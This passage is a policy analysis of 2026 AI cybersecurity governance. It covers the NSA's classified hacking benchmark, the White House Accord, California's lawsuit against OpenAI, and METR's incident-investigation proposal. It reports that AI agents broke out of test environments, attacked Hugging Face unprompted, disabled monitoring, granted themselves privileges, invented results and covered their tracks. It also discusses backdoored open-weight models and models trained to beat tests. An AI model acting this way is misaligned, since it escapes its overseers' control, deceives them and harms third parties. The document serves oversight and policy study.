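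The order told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability by 1 August and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. The NSA has the expertise, but it also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence, so early access to a strong model serves more than one purpose for it.

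Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes an order under which developers can volunteer a model for assessment. If the model meets the threshold, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and they can work with the government to choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

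Adam Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, and Conner could not tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious loss, because Britain's AISI has produced much of the best independent evidence about these models. Sharing evidently hasn't stopped entirely, since AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which would have needed OpenAI's cooperation.

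Secrecy is the main weakness of the American system. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria. Keeping the tasks secret is reasonable because developers could otherwise train their models on them. But the NSA could publish what kinds of target it uses, whether anyone defends them and how many attempts a model gets, without revealing the tasks. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether a score above the threshold means much.

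Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests. A dozen consecutive attempts at the Zero Energy range would take GPT-6.2 Astra about eight days at its median speed, and GPT-6 Astra about three weeks. Thirty days isn't enough to build new tests, since AISI spent five months on that range alone.

This measure would be the worst affected if benchmarks overstated the risk, because the benchmark score itself triggers it. A false alarm would delay defenders by up to a month, which is tolerable occasionally but not if every new model crosses the threshold.

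### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which have published their own hacking thresholds, are not on the list.

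The Accord contained four commitments but no dates, so on 3 December the White House announced deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

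These deadlines are easier to meet than they sound. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The standards are also internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against rules the company wrote. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes part of the deal as "police yourselves".

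The controls also seem aimed more at agents that misbehave than at criminals who misuse them. In the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." An agent that attacks a hospital because its user asked it to is doing what that user expects.

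Defenders of the Accord can reply that a weak promise with a date is better than none, and that it may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. The administration's AI task force has 120 days from early October, until about the start of February, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. A company that breaks even a voluntary public promise may face legal consequences, as OpenAI is finding in California.

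The case for the Accord does not depend on benchmarks. Even if benchmarks overstated the risk of misuse, companies would still need someone to check that their agents stay within the systems they are authorized to use.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than offensive agents. One forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other covers public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

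Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment they could escape from, and it ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

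OpenAI answers that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but it does little to show that the problem was unforeseeable, because if every lab knew about it, OpenAI could have foreseen it too.

The complaint objects that OpenAI removes safeguards while testing and training its models. Testers have to remove them because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. An order to keep the safeguards on would make OpenAI's capability tests nearly worthless. A court could address the actual failure by ordering OpenAI to isolate the tests properly and monitor them around the clock, since OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim.

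The case could also discourage companies from being open. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A company that sees its safety research quoted in a lawsuit has a reason to publish less of it. Making such reports compulsory is probably the best answer. Bonta already accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the state details of the other incidents.

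Even a complete win for California would leave mostly open whether developers are liable when others misuse their models, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted, during OpenAI's own test. When a criminal uses a public model to rob a bank, the criminal is an independent wrongdoer, and the developer can cite the safeguards the criminal had to bypass.

The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each Californian the company had misled, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

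Four days earlier, advocacy organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law to halt further development of the companies' models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their case looks weaker, partly because private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property. The incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also vary widely in seriousness, from unauthorised access to an Australian government health database to getting round a paywall on vote counts in Georgia. A freeze would be a very broad remedy for the paywall incident, and it would also stop work on models that defenders use.

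If benchmarks were found to exaggerate agents' capabilities, Bonta's claims about July would still hold, because the agents did get into Hugging Face, but his argument that the public faces a continuing danger would be somewhat weaker.

### Helping the defenders who were left out

In April 2026, IAPS proposed that the US government help two groups that Project Glasswing mostly missed, including the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic offered $100 million of free model use, mainly to large technology firms, but gave only $4 million to open-source security organisations. Some of the free use may have reached maintainers, though IAPS could not tell how much. Mythos cost about five times as much as Opus 4.6, which made it too expensive for most independent researchers to run on maintainers' behalf.

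Glasswing did not appear to include Siemens, Rockwell, Schneider Electric or other major manufacturers of the equipment that controls power grids, water plants and factories. IAPS wants America's national laboratories to set up an equivalent programme with these companies.

These proposals respond to a demonstrated ability to find flaws, so the government could act before an attack. The obvious objection is that maintainers already get more reports than they can handle, as curl's did, and that much industrial equipment will never get a fix. Finding more flaws in that equipment could just add to the list of flaws nobody can repair.

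IAPS makes a decent proposal for open-source software, which is to pay people for fixing flaws as well as finding them. It points to a German programme that rewards both the researcher who finds a flaw and the maintainer who fixes it. It would also protect funding for the public databases of known flaws and for the federal service that scans organisations for unpatched systems. Its proposal for old industrial equipment is less convincing. Manufacturers can fix the products they still support and tell owners which of the others to isolate, but someone has to pay for isolating them.

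IAPS also wants the government to buy only from suppliers that follow secure development standards, to prevent new flaws. This would take years to have much effect, but a supplier that fixes a flaw before release can save thousands of customers from having to install an update.

Nearly all of these measures would be worth taking even if the benchmarks were badly wrong, because hospitals and water companies were slow to install security fixes long before Mythos. The exception is special access to top models, which would be poor value if those models found little that cheaper tools miss.

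IAPS proposes a Bureau of Cyber Statistics, or a similar office within the US cybersecurity agency, and better use of a law that requires critical infrastructure operators to report incidents. This proposal may be the most useful one for settling the argument about benchmarks. Mandatory reports would reduce reporting bias, though they couldn't show how much harm AI had added. A consistent count over several years would be far better than the current mix of breach totals and vendors' case studies.

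### Investigating incidents from outside

METR wants AI companies to log every serious case of an agent acting against its developers' or users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or at least review the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what this would involve. Investigators would need to:

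- run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would be expensive for a large model.

The trigger here is an incident, whether or not anyone was harmed. In May 2026 METR published 44 cases from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra privileges, invented results or covered their tracks. California's figure of more than 80 is for OpenAI alone. The two counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions, so comparing them is of very little use for judging whether the problem is getting worse. A shared definition would be an easy first step toward comparable counts.

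Companies will object that this much access exposes trade secrets and hacking methods. A full investigation could also take weeks or months, by which time the company may have trained the next model. METR accepts the point about time and suggests a quick, narrower inquiry first to establish the basic facts. Confidentiality is manageable if the full report goes only to a regulator. METR's brief investigation at OpenAI showed that outsiders can learn a lot in a few days, but it happened because OpenAI agreed to it. A company with more to hide could refuse, so the proposal won't work in the cases that matter most unless a law requires companies to cooperate.

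A company also can't log incidents it hasn't noticed. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble in July, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Victims need some way to add incidents to the log themselves.

METR focuses mainly on why agents misbehave, which may be of little help in predicting what criminals will do with them. But detailed records of real break-ins would be more valuable if benchmarks turned out to be misleading.

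### Adding defenders to the tests

None of the published rules specifically requires testing an agent against people who are trying to stop it, but governments could add that requirement. IAPS wants the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency and the Department of Energy to test models jointly, and such a programme would have the staff and networks to run these tests. Testers could run the same agent on the same network with and without a security team, and record how long the team took to notice the agent and what it had stolen by then.

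A government test network with a published standard of defence would also give companies something to measure against when applying their own rules. Meta's first hacking threshold, for example, is an automated takeover of a company-sized network protected according to best practice, but the Frontier Model Forum admits there is limited agreement on what "best practice" means.

Cost is a serious obstacle. Ten runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would need about 150 hours of monitoring, with several people on each shift. Ten runs would also give only a rough estimate of how well the team performs. If the team stopped the agent in eight of them, the team's true success rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The team would also know that an attack was coming, unlike a real team on a night shift.

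Testers can deal with the last problem by mixing attacks with quiet days and ordinary user activity, though this makes the test even longer. They could reduce the cost by using automated defences for most runs and human defenders for a few. The results would be rough but still useful, because there is so little evidence on this question.

A more worrying objection is that a developer could train its model to beat the test, and so teach it to hide what the test is meant to detect. The government should therefore give the people who train models only the overall result, not the detailed records.

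This test is the most direct way to find out whether benchmarks overstate the risk. It would be worth running if it kept governments from restricting models whose attacks a competent security team can stop.

### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees urged the government to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They also want the United States to build up its own open models. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models, and the chairs warn that removing them later would take years.

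This proposal applies to models based on where they come from, regardless of any score, incident or harm. It would do almost nothing to stop hackers, since criminals don't bid for federal contracts and can download the same models from anywhere. It would also deprive contractors of cheap tools that could help them find flaws.

The better argument for such a ban is that a developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code, or to behave differently in certain circumstances, and users would struggle to detect this by examining the weights. Running the model on their own computers would keep their data in-house but wouldn't make the code any safer. This risk is a good reason to keep such models out of a power station's control room, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor from using one to summarise documents, where a person can read the result. Testing every model considered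 for a sensitive job, including American ones, would be fairer, but the tests might miss a well-hidden fault.

The plan to build stronger American open models conflicts with the goal of security, because attackers could use those models too. A government that wants both security and open models has to test the models before release. The June order allows such testing but doesn't require it. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to open-weight models, including Chinese ones that a developer offers in Europe, but a fine would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

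IAPS would rather slow China down by keeping export controls on advanced chips, because computing power helps both to train stronger models and to run them on long attacks. It estimated in April that Chinese models were about seven months behind and could match Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. On that estimate, such controls give defenders a matter of months.

If benchmarks overstated the risk of hacking, the case for banning Chinese models in sensitive work would be just as strong, because it rests on distrust of the developer. General limits on releasing open weights would be much harder to defend. They immediately burden researchers and small companies, and the main reason to accept that burden is the belief that a model with a high score is dangerous.
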